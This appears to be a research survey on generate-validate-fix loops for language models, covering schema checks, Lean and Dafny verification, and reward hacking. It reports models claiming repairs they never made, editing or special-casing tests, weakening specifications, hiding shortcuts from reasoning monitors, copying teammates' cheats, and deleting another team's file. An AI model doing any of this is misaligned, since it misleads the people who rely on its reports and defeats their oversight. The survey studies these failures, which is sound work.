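The researchers could control how much Qwen edited by changing its internal activations along a direction associated with its judgment that code is buggy. Pushing the activations away from that judgment stopped the edits completely, which preserved every correct program but left every incorrect one unrepaired. Reducing the model's tendency to edit therefore does not make it better at distinguishing real bugs from imaginary ones.

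### Stuck on the reported line

A model can get stuck on an error even when the diagnostic is precise, if the cause is somewhere other than where the diagnostic points. Talukder, Mridul and Seneviratne (2026), in *Towards Automated Ontology Generation from Unstructured Text*, built a system that turns life insurance contracts into ontologies, which are formal descriptions of concepts and their relations. A parser checked the syntax of each file and a reasoning program checked its logic. An agent using a model with about 30 billion parameters then repaired any errors.

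Most successful runs needed no repairs. Others took up to about 50 repair cycles to fix a minor syntax error, and some continued until a person stopped them. The official limit was 1,000 cycles.

The agent's logs include runs that got stuck because it could not find the cause of an error. In the ontology's file format, a missing full stop can cause an error dozens of lines later. The agent had instructions to read widely around the reported line, for example 200 lines in each direction, but it often kept reading the same few lines. In the stuck runs, it guessed, adding commas, semicolons and repeated statements that made the file longer without fixing it.

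Memory was another problem. To save space, the system deleted the record of the agent's edits after each failed cycle and had the model summarize its attempts instead. The summaries rarely broke the loop. A list of the exact edits already tried might have worked better, though Talukder and colleagues did not test this.

Talukder and colleagues tested a different way of writing the ontology, in which one agent listed what the contract required, another planned the structure, a third wrote the file and a fourth reviewed it. A panel of five language models rated the results higher, at 3.33 out of 5 instead of 1.33 for one contract and 3.00 instead of 2.33 for the other. Talukder and colleagues attribute the improvement to planning before the first draft, not to better repairs. The average score for answering test questions with database queries barely changed, and each method had only one run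 per contract.

A more direct solution to the repair problem would be for the validator to find the last complete statement before the error and include in the diagnostic everything from there to the reported line. The repair would then not rely on the agent to look further back.

### Repairs that exist only in the model's report

Sometimes the model explains a repair convincingly but returns the artifact unchanged. Wang-Lin and colleagues show an example in which Gemini described a misplaced `break` statement and then replaced the code with an identical copy.

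*ReadingMachine* (Morrissey, 2026) describes this problem in a larger system that summarises a collection of documents by theme. Every claim assigned to a theme had to appear in that theme's summary, so when a theme had too many claims, the summary reached the output limit and the JSON was cut off. The system then prompted the model to revise its list of themes, mainly by splitting the overloaded ones.

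The model kept returning the same themes, even when it was shown all the earlier failures. Morrissey then required it to explain what it had repaired, and it sometimes reported changes but left the failing themes untouched. He calls this "performative repair" and suggests that the model was biased toward themes that made sense as ideas, even if they were too large to process.

One call diagnosed the problem and wrote a repair plan, and another carried it out without seeing the earlier explanations. This separation was not enough, because the planner still split coherent themes too rarely. Repairs worked when the first call was told only to break up the failing themes, with no mention of elegance. A later call could tidy the result as long as it didn't make any theme too large again.

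In the one full run that Morrissey reports, the number of failing themes was four, then two, two, one and zero. There was no comparison run with the old method. The total number of themes stayed at 34 throughout, so the counts don't show how much splitting took place.

The same system lost about a third of its citations while rewriting summaries. When Morrissey gave the model the missing citations and asked for a complete new summary, the model restored only about a third of them. It worked better to have the model write a patch containing the exact sentence to change and its replacement, which ordinary code then applied. The final report had 137 citations from a collection of 152 documents. Some patches probably failed because the model misquoted the sentence that the code had to find.

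### Matching the remedy to the failure

| Failure | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model repeats a rejected answer | Filter out earlier answers in code | Improved two Llama 4 models, but not to their targets |
| A repair breaks another check | Rerun every check and point out new failures | Rerunning finds regressions, but Agyekum and Santos did not test pointing them out |
| The last version is worse than an earlier one | Keep the best version so far | Most regressions in the Terraform runs never recovered |
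| A rewrite loses correct settings | Make smaller edits | Conflicting |
| The model reports a change it hasn't made | Compare the versions, or have code apply a patch | Patches restored more citations in one system |
| The model avoids the necessary change | Give that change its own call | Worked in one system after separating plan and edit had failed |

Smaller edits are the least certain of these remedies. Agyekum and Santos propose locking the parts that pass and changing only those that fail, because regressions came with larger rewrites, but difficult tasks may cause both. In Wang-Lin and colleagues' experiment, small edits did more damage than complete rewrites, perhaps partly because the prompt asked for the single most important bug in programs that often had none. The size of an edit may matter less than whether the model has correct information about what is wrong and what it must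 leave alone. Pan and colleagues had good reason to request a whole function when the cause of an error could be outside the flagged line.

A loop that rechecks only the reported error cannot detect regressions, so it needs to rerun every check. Rerunning the checks doesn't prevent regressions, which still occurred in the Terraform study even though Checkov reran its checks in every round. It also doesn't protect against damage that the checks don't cover. Agyekum and Santos cite *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026), in which using a security scanner to approve or reject changes raised the rate of hidden security degradation from 12.5% to 20.8%.

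Keeping the best version guarantees that the final result passes at least as many checks as any earlier one. The average benefit may be small. In the Terraform runs, the average pass rate fell only from 83.4% after the fourth repair to 82.6% after the fifth, and even that drop may have occurred because the set of active runs had changed. The benefit could be much greater for a single run that loses an important access restriction.

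A loop can combine several of these safeguards. In this version, `passed` and `failed` run every check:

```
best = artifact                                # the first draft, already rejected
seen = [artifact]
broken = none
for round in 1, 2, ..., budget:
    candidate = model(task, best, failed(best), passed(best), broken)
    if candidate in seen:
        break                                  # no change, or a cycle
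    seen.append(candidate)
    if failed(candidate) is empty:
        return candidate                       # accepted
    if candidate passes more checks than best:
        best = candidate
        broken = none
    else:
        broken = checks that best passes and candidate fails
return hand_to_person(best)
```

The model always repairs the best version so far and receives a list of the checks that must keep passing. If a repair makes things worse, the loop discards it but gives the model a list of the checks it broke. An exact repeat ends the loop, although a fresh start may be worth trying before a person takes over. None of these studies tested this combination.

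The comparison also needs a fixed list of checks. If a model deletes a storage bucket, the bucket's failed encryption check disappears, and the file may score better even though it no longer does what the user asked. The loop should count a missing check as a failure. The developer may also want to give some checks more weight, since a version that passes two more logging checks but gives everyone access to the data is not an improvement.

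## Which errors pass every schema check?

Any error that leaves the artifact in the required form will pass a schema check. The check works only from the schema and the artifact, but whether the artifact is correct also depends on the request, the source document and the state of the world. Two artifacts can therefore be equally valid when only one is right:

```
{"room": "Cedar", "date": "2026-12-08", "start": "14:00", "end": "16:00", "attendees": 12}
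{"room": "Cedar", "date": "2026-12-15", "start": "14:00", "end": "16:00", "attendees": 12}
```

Suppose two users write on 4 December, one asking for a booking "next Tuesday" and the other for "Tuesday the week after next". The correct dates are the 8th and the 15th, respectively. The schema check does the same calculation for both users, so it must give the same result for a booking on the 8th, and that result is wrong for one of them. A stricter schema would help only if someone wrote the right date into it, which would mean solving the problem before running the check.

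The loop stops without a diagnostic when it accepts an artifact with one of these errors, as with any false acceptance. Repairs can increase the number of these errors, because correcting an artifact's form lets any wrong content through to the next program.

### Wrong values in valid JSON

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models fill valid JSON with wrong values. The researchers tested 21 models on records that each contain a source text, a question and a JSON schema for the answer. The records came from Wikipedia passages (5,000), PDF documents such as tables and old scans (209), and meeting transcripts (115). The researchers supplied everything as text, so the results don't depend on how well a model reads images or understands speech. The models ran at temperature 0, with reasoning switched off where possible and the schema given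 only in the prompt.

The benchmark has seven metrics. The table shows how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did on the Wikipedia records.

| Metric | What it measures | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| JSON pass rate | outputs that parse and satisfy the schema | 99.9% |
| Type safety | values of the right JSON type | 99.9% |
| Path recall | expected fields that are present | 99.6% |
| Structure coverage | overlap between expected and produced fields | 99.2% |
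| Faithfulness | word overlap with the correct values | 88.7% |
| Value accuracy | values that match the correct ones exactly | 82.5% |
| Perfect response | whole objects that match exactly | 48.6% |

All four measures of form are above 99%, but fewer than half of the objects match the reference completely. Almost every output satisfied the schema, so a schema check would have caught almost none of these mismatches.

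In Singh and colleagues' tests on Wikipedia records, the sixteen models with more than 97% schema compliance got 17–25% of values wrong. The paper reports 17–31% for such models, but the 31% is for GPT-OSS-20B, which satisfied the schema only 85.8% of the time and scored zero on every value in an invalid output.

Even the narrower range overstates the number of real errors, because the scoring requires an exact match. It counts "First of December" as wrong where the reference has "December 1st", and it penalizes correct list items if their order differs. One published schema also has a free-text field for the model's reasoning, which would rarely match the reference word for word. But some mismatches are real errors. In one meeting, the speakers gave a product's target market as 15 to 35 years, and a model wrote "25 to 35". In another record, a model described a musician as an "American country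 music artist" although the passage did not mention a nationality.

Singh and colleagues sort failures into five types: invalid JSON, schema violations, wrong values, missing fields and wrong types. A schema check catches most of these, but it misses wrong values and some omissions, such as a missing third item in a list that can be any length.

The highest value accuracy fell from 83.0% on Wikipedia passages to 67.2% on documents and 23.7% on meetings. The meeting transcripts were about eight times as long as the passages. Their reference answers also include free-form phrases such as "Write baseline for prototype", so exact matching is especially likely to reject correct answers that are worded differently. The true accuracy on meetings is therefore probably well above 23.7%.

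Enforcing the schema made little difference to value accuracy. On the meeting records, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's pass rate from 86.0% to 95.6% but its value accuracy only from 23.7% to 27.0%. GPT-5.4's pass rate unexpectedly fell from 86.9% to 80.8%, and its value accuracy stayed almost the same.

In the email tests by Tenckhoff and colleagues, the errors left after schema enforcement were mostly wrong values. Without enforcement, 36.8% of the faulty outputs from the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model lacked a required field. With enforcement, none did, but 99.7% contained a wrong value. GPT-4o never left out a required field, with or without enforcement, but enforcement increased its faulty outputs from 473 to 555 out of 995, and 98% of those contained a wrong value.

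### Restaurant orders

A wrong value matters more when software acts on it. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) introduces OrderBench, a benchmark in which a model turns a customer's sentence into an order that a restaurant's system could execute. The benchmark has 300 orders, 30 in each of ten categories, for a menu of seven items. The model must accept the order, ask for clarification or reject it for safety reasons. It must also list the items and any allergies or dietary limits the customer mentioned.

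Li tested four open models, first with the schema only in the prompt and then with the provider enforcing it. Semantic success means the whole object was right. An unsafe acceptance is an accepted order that the restaurant must not carry out, because it conflicts with an allergy or diet or includes something the restaurant can't supply. In each cell, the first figure is for the prompt alone and the second is for enforcement.

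| Model | Schema validity | Semantic success | Unsafe acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% → 100% | 83.0% → 81.3% | 0.3% → 0.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 100% → 100% | 31.3% → 30.7% | 15.0% → 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.7% → 100% | 31.7% → 36.0% | 13.3% → 8.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.7% → 100% | 0.0% → 2.0% | 45.0% → 41.7% |

Enforcement made every output schema-valid but barely changed how many orders were right. It reduced unsafe acceptances for the two smallest models, by 5.0 and 3.3 percentage points. Qwen3 produced valid JSON every time without enforcement, but about 15% of its outputs were still orders the restaurant should not have carried out.

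One customer asked for "Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado." The correct order has two entries, one bowl with avocado and one without. Qwen3 wrote a single entry with a quantity of 2 and avocado on both. Another customer said, "No dairy for me, add cheese sauce to fries." Qwen3 accepted this order, but should have rejected it for allergen safety. Gemma accepted satay noodles for a customer who had just mentioned a peanut allergy.

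Semantic success is a strict measure, and some failures are much less serious than these. With enforcement, GPT-OSS was fully right on only 37% of the 30 orders that conflicted with a diet. But it chose the wrong status for only four of all 300 orders, so at least 15 of its 19 failures on diet conflicts had the right status and an error elsewhere in the object. It made no unsafe acceptances.

A better schema could have prevented some of the errors. Qwen3 accepted a burger with pineapple, which was not an available addition, and the output still passed the schema check. A schema that listed the permitted additions for each item would have blocked the pineapple, but the model might then have chosen another value instead of asking the customer, as with the room called "Maple". Such a list would not help with the vegan bowls, because two bowls with avocado is a reasonable order for another customer.

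The benchmark is small and synthetic. Li wrote templates for the customers' sentences, each conversation has only one turn, and all the models received the same prompt. The models are far weaker than the strongest of late 2026. The error rates are therefore a poor guide to what a current system would do in a real restaurant, but they show that schema validity can be perfect when correctness is as low as 2% or as high as 81%.

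### Five kinds of error that get through

Errors that pass a schema check can be sorted by what went wrong. The booking examples are invented, except the wrong Tuesday, which comes from the running example.

| Error | In a room booking | In the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 15 December instead of 8 December | "25 to 35" for an age range of 15 to 35 |
| Invented but plausible value | 10 attendees when the user gave no number | "American" added to a musician's occupation |
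| Lost negation or scope | Oak, when the user wrote "any room except Oak" | avocado on both bowls |
| Omitted optional content | no projector, though the user asked for one | a processing time without the stated "30 minutes" |
| Wrong decision to act | a booking, when the user only asked whether Oak was free | fries with cheese sauce for a customer who avoids dairy |

A change to the schema can replace one of these errors with another. If the number of attendees is optional, the model can leave it out even when the user has given it. If the field is required, the model has to write a number even when the user gave none. Even if the schema allows `null`, an invented value such as 10 will still pass.

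Lost negation and scope are hard for a validator to catch because every part of the artifact can have a basis in the request. The customer did ask for two bowls and avocado, so a check that looked up each value in the request would find both. The error is in how the model combined them. Li's four models together got only 19.2% of the scope orders right under enforcement. GPT-OSS did much better, at 70%, but got only 63% of the orders that removed an ingredient right.

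Wrongly deciding to act is often the most serious error, because it starts something that should not have happened. Under enforcement, the models in Li's study, taken together, accepted 51.7% of the orders for unavailable items and 35.8% of those that conflicted with an allergy. A booking schema with no status such as "needs clarification" forces the model to book something to pass.

### Formal statements that say something else

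Proof assistants are much stronger validators than schemas, but they have the same limit. Lean, which mathematicians use to check proofs by computer, checks that a formal statement is well formed, for example that it compares numbers with numbers, and checks every step of any proof supplied with it. Neither check compares the statement with the English sentence it is supposed to express.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had several systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proofs. One was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could send its drafts to Lean and repair the errors. Of its final statements, 87.2% compiled, but two language-model judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful to the textbook. Human reviewers examined the 67 statements that compiled but failed the judges' test, and confirmed by majority that 54 were wrong.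 Nearly a quarter of the textbook statements had therefore become valid Lean with a different meaning.

The researchers also ran this agent, a generate-validate-fix loop, without Lean's feedback. The feedback accounted for most of the agent's gain in compiling statements, but the judges considered nearly half of the extra statements that the repairs got through the validator unfaithful. The judges are somewhat too strict, so the true share is probably lower.

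A repair can pass the compiler by removing whatever caused the error. *Sage* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026) explains that loops with only compiler feedback often make a statement well-typed by dropping a condition or making it trivial. Suppose the original problem is to find the smallest number with some property. If "smallest" is hard to formalise, a repair may leave only the claim that some number has the property. That claim compiles and is usually easier to prove.

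Swapping quantifiers is an equally small change, and *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) lists it among the common ones. "Every meeting has a room" and "there is one room that every meeting has" use the same words and types, but the second is a much stronger claim. On the paper's benchmark of 2,183 pairs of English and Lean statements, type-checking detected only 41.2% of the statements whose meaning had changed.

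Proving a formal statement does not show that it is a correct translation, because a mistranslation can also be true. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, no case satisfies them, and any conclusion follows. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the problem assumes that 3<sup>x</sup> = 5. The researchers changed a correct result in the reasoning from 45 to 51, and Kimina, a specialised translation model, then declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, so the theorem became provable even with the wrong result. When the researchers gave it the original version with 45, Kimina correctly treated x as a real number.

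Cornish and colleagues tested whether systems that translate mathematics into Lean repair errors in the original, which they call silent correction. They took 12,784 steps from correct solutions, had a language model introduce an error into each, and translated both versions with eight systems. A separate program then tried to prove or refute the results. All four specialised translators often turned wrong steps into provable statements. The other four systems were general-purpose models (GPT-5.2, Qwen Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7), and they did so less often. Among the specialised translators, those that were better at translating correct steps were also more likely to repair incorrect ones, probably because their training rewarded provable statements.

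Silent correction would be useful to someone who wanted a theorem to add to a library, but it defeats the purpose of a loop that uses Lean to check a model's reasoning, because mistakes in that reasoning would pass the check.

A check that compares meanings can also miss contradictory assumptions. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes formalising an entry on the zeros of Fresnel integrals. The Lean statement looked faithful when translated back into English, but a review of the proof found that two of the assumptions contradicted each other. The project now has a program that replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one and reruns the proof. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion.

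The newest models make far fewer translation errors. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translate the same 227 statements in a single attempt, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of each model's translations, compared with 21% of its own single attempts. A closer review of the 54 translations it had rejected from the two newer models found that only four were wrong, all of which Lean would still have accepted. Most of the remaining gap for these models therefore came from the judge rejecting correct translations.

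### Programs that meet an empty specification

Verified programming has a similar gap. In the language Dafny, a programmer can state what a method must guarantee when it finishes, which is called a postcondition, and a verifier tries to prove that the code does so for every permitted input. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, illustrate the problem with a method that should return the largest number in a list. Written out in Dafny, their example looks roughly like this:

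```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int)
{
  result >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The `ensures` line is the postcondition, and it requires only that the result isn't negative. The method returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7], and Dafny correctly verifies it.

A verifier has less to check when a program has no postcondition. Vempaty and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for HumanEval, using a prompt from earlier research. The verifier accepted 99.1% of 1,640 programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those programs, Dafny checked only things like whether the program terminates and stays within the bounds of its lists.

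Nevertheless, 92.6% of these programs passed the original HumanEval tests. The model had copied the form of the example in the prompt, which had no postcondition either. The measurement is therefore evidence about what "verified" meant in that experiment, not about Claude's ability to write specifications. On harder problems from LiveCodeBench, the verifier accepted 9,731 of 10,550 programs, but only 5,819 passed the tests.

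Requiring a real specification helps, but it doesn't catch every error. Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that rejects a program unless its postcondition refers to a separately written specification. Of the fully verified Rust programs it produced, 11.5% failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another, though some of these failures may have come from the translation into Rust or from the tests themselves. On the second benchmark, 1,316 verified programs passed the hidden tests. The researchers then ran further checks on these programs, including whether the postcondition would reject wrong outputs, and only 535 (40.7%) passed them all. A correct program can therefore come with a specification too weak to reject an incorrect one.

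When models write specifications, they rarely write completely empty ones but often write weak ones. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 programs that Verus, a verifier for Rust, had accepted. Models including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick had written the specifications and proofs. About 1.4% of the postconditions were true of every possible output, but only 42.3% of the programs passed all three checks, which looked for empty specifications, tried concrete inputs and outputs, and compared each specification with a reference.

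The other 57.7% were not necessarily wrong. Some checks never finished, and more than half of the flagged programs failed only because Verus couldn't prove that their specification matched the reference. The researchers had firmer evidence of errors in about a quarter of the accepted programs, either a failed test case or a proof that the specification was empty. A review of 61 suspicious references also found probable defects in 36.

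In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a function should return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The generated specification requires the result to have the right length but doesn't require it to come from the collection. For a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], it would allow the answer [9].

An incomplete specification can look thorough. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) includes a task to sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification requires that the result be in order, and that a number be in the result if and only if it is in the input and occurs exactly once in the result. A model submitted a program that always returns the empty list, and the proof checker accepted it. The empty list is in order, and because it contains no numbers, both sides of the "if and only if" are false for every number, so the second requirement also holds.

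*Re:Form* (2025) found a similar balance between weak and trivial Dafny specifications in a smaller sample of 115 failures by a 3-billion-parameter model. Sixty of the specifications were too weak, four were trivial, and the verifier could not prove the other 51. The weak ones often passed the verifier on their own and failed only when the researchers compared them with the intended specification.

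The problem is older than language models. *DafnyCert* (2026) defines a specification as weak if two programs can both satisfy it and still return different outputs for the same valid input. It reports that earlier researchers found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, and that each bug would have let an incorrect program pass. Some specifications that are weak by this definition are harmless, because a task may have several acceptable answers. For example, a booking program may be free to choose any available room that is large enough.

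A higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean better specifications. In one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, the share of tasks on which Verus accepted the model's program was 24 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-Reasoner than for Llama 4 Maverick. But on the tasks the researchers could score for both models, there was no clear difference in how often the specifications were correct.

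## Do models learn to satisfy the check instead of the task?

Some models do learn to satisfy the check instead of the task. Training that rewards a model whenever its output passes a check teaches it to use diagnostics, but also rewards passing without doing the task. In a December 2026 comparison of 20 models, agents took such shortcuts in under 1% to over 60% of runs, depending on the model. Clear instructions and protected tests lower the rate, though not always to zero.

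### Honest errors and shaped artifacts

The model chose the wrong Tuesday because it misread the request, and it would have written the same date without a validator. In other cases, the model changes an artifact to satisfy the check, such as by cutting the number of attendees in a booking from 12 to 8 so that Birch will pass. Researchers call this reward hacking, or cheating, which means passing by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

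| Way of passing | Example |
|---|---|
| Special-casing a visible test | a function that returns the expected answer for the tested input and is wrong for others |
| Deleting the failing part | removing a storage bucket that fails its encryption check |
| Filling a required field with a placeholder | "TBD" as the reason for a booking, or the word `sorry` in place of a Lean proof, which Lean accepts with only a warning |
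| Loosening the check | changing the expected value in the test file |

It can be hard to tell from one artifact whether an error is honest or was shaped by the check. A better test is to change the check and run the model again. An honest error will usually stay the same, while one shaped by the check will change to fit the new check. Neither kind requires intent. Dropping the word "smallest" from a Lean translation after a compiler error, for example, may just be the easiest edit that compiles.

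A validator is less reliable than it looks when a model shapes its artifacts to pass the check. Suppose a validator accepts 5% of wrong artifacts in a sample where the errors were made without regard to the check. Once the model starts shaping its artifacts to pass, its errors will be concentrated among those the check misses, and the validator may accept most of the wrong artifacts.

### Training on validator results

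Developers can train a model inside a repair loop. The model attempts a task, reads the diagnostic and tries again, up to a limit. The training program then gives the whole run a reward, typically 1 if the last artifact passes and 0 if it doesn't, and adjusts the model to make the steps in rewarded runs more likely. Over many thousands of runs, the model gets better at whatever led to a pass.

An early example is SCoRe, which Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. Between its two attempts, the model received only a request to try again, with no diagnostic, but the training program compared both answers with the answer key. Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it revised its answers, a typical result for intrinsic self-correction at the time.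 After training, its accuracy rose from 60.0% to 64.4% with revision. The paper's reported gain of 15.6 points is the difference between these two changes, not a rise in accuracy.

Rewarding only correct answers also left a loophole in SCoRe's training. The model tended to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged, which earned the reward without any correction. To discourage this, Kumar and colleagues added a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse.

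The gains were larger with real execution feedback. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 on competitive programming problems, with up to three attempts per problem. The model received the results of a few public tests, but the reward also depended on hidden tests. The 70-billion-parameter version improved from solving 27.5% of problems to solving 40.1%.

Proof checkers can serve the same purpose. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learned to revise its proofs using Lean's error messages. With 32 attempts per problem, the 32-billion-parameter version proved 88.1% of the problems in MiniF2F, a set of formalised competition problems, and 90.4% when it could also revise failed proofs. Revising proofs during use therefore added about six problems, but this difference doesn't show how much training on revisions had already improved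 the first attempts.

A proof checker is also harder to exploit than a set of tests, provided that someone else sets the statement to be proved and the loop rejects placeholders. If the model can change the statement, it can make the problem easier instead of solving it.

### Why the same reward favours shortcuts

The training reward depends only on whether the check passed. A correct program and one that special-cases the tests get the same reward, so training makes both more likely. Training also reinforces unintentional mistakes if the validator regularly misses them.

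A simple model shows when the shortcut wins. Let h be the chance that an honest attempt passes, and d the chance that the check catches a shortcut:

```
expected reward of an honest attempt = h
expected reward of a shortcut        = 1 − d

the shortcut pays better when d < 1 − h
```

For honest attempts to get a higher average reward than shortcuts, the check has to catch more than 10% of shortcuts if honest attempts pass 90% of the time, and more than 70% if they pass only 30% of the time. Hard tasks therefore need better checks, and developers most want to train on hard tasks. Training can reinforce a shortcut only if the model tries it at least once.

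Penalising shortcuts that the check catches reduces the share it must catch to discourage them. With a penalty of 1, the expected reward of a shortcut falls to 1 − 2d, so at h = 0.3 the check needs to catch only 35%. But the penalty applies only to detected shortcuts, so it also favours those that are harder to detect.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also acted on the model's written reasoning. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, gives the measurements, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main ones. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

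If both measures cover the same shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, hacking-related terms stayed about as common, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention its shortcuts less often. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger runs.

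*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites an experiment in which a monitor that read the model's reasoning became part of the reward. Under strong training pressure, the model kept taking shortcuts but wrote reasoning that hid them. The paper also cites work in which concealment arose even when the penalty covered only the final actions, so keeping the reasoning out of the reward reduces the risk without removing it. For a developer who reads a model's explanations to find faulty repairs, an explanation that mentions no shortcut is therefore weak evidence that the model took none.

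### Tests that no honest program can pass

Shortcuts are usually hard to count because someone has to inspect each artifact and decide why it passed. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by changing the tests in two programming benchmarks so that they contradict the written task. For example, if the task is to recognise prime numbers, the altered test might require the answer "not prime" for 7. A correct program fails, so any program that passes must have violated the specification.

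One set has 103 short exercises from LiveCodeBench. The other has 349 tasks from SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes a bug in a real code repository. Each task comes in two versions, one with a wrong expected value and one with two tests that contradict each other. The models worked in a loop with up to ten submissions and saw the failed tests after each one. They were told to stop and explain if they found a flawed test.

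GPT-5 passed 76% of the repository tasks with one wrong expected value, but only 2.9% of the short exercises. When the repository tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the test files. OpenAI's models used a wider mix of methods, including special cases for the tested inputs and programs that returned different outputs for the same input.

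Allowing several submissions made the problem worse. Averaged over all the models, it raised the share of impossible tasks passed from 33% to 38%, and the share of ordinary repository tasks solved from 80% to 83%. A developer who set the number of repair rounds by pass rate alone would count both increases as progress.

Models were more likely to pass the impossible version of a task if its original version was easy. This doesn't fit the idea that models take shortcuts because a task is too hard. Zhong and colleagues point out that taking a shortcut in a large repository also requires some understanding of the code.

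These rates overstate how often agents in a typical loop would take shortcuts. Every task had a broken test, and in the main experiment the agents had to complete a fixed number of turns, so an honest agent could not stop early. A pass also doesn't prove that the model deliberately took a shortcut. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 was supposed to replace some outdated settings but kept giving them priority, as the altered test required, and defended this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether that was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

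Models also often take shortcuts where an honest solution exists. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of 22 models on 23 security exercises that required finding a hidden piece of text. Without any instruction against cheating, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% legitimately.

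Unlike *ImpossibleBench*, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) uses ordinary terminal and coding tasks. Each task contains a planted exploit, and a program can detect when an agent uses it. The benchmark can therefore count the shortcuts agents take, and needs neither impossible tasks nor human reviewers to do so.

### How much do current models differ?

The safety-testing company Gray Swan launched the newest comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. Its benchmark measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that each variant ran five times.

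| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be noise, but the order near the top is less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Models from the same company, such as Google's, also differ widely, so knowing the developer is a poor substitute for testing the model that a loop will use.

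The benchmark covers more than fooling a validator. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a large file that another team was still using. A high score may therefore come partly from recklessness with other people's files, and a model with a low score may still have a weakness in one kind of check. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

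There are few figures from everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the complaints, and we can't calculate a rate from them without knowing how many tasks went well.

### Shortcuts that spread between agents

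A model that rarely cheats when working alone may cheat often after seeing a cheat succeed. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly on LiveCodeBench exercises from *ImpossibleBench*, each with one faulty test. The agents had instructions not to special-case or bypass the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents in a team could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected.

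The results here are from separate experiments with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model behind most of the agents.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty file, and nothing about how acceptance worked | 6% |
| Only a sentence explaining that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| One teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
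| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always as rejected | 34% |

The effect in the second row does not depend on teammates. Adding one sentence about how the check works, of a kind found in many repair prompts, raised the number of agents that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. Vaid's explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. Their written reasoning supports this, and so does the audit note, which reduced copying even though it changed only the label.

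The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. Rejected cheats probably still had an effect because a teammate's cheat also shows an agent a working method.

The results again varied by model. GPT-4.1 cheated in 9% of cases without an accepted cheat in the file and 86% with one, while gpt-5.6-terra went from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This ranking may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

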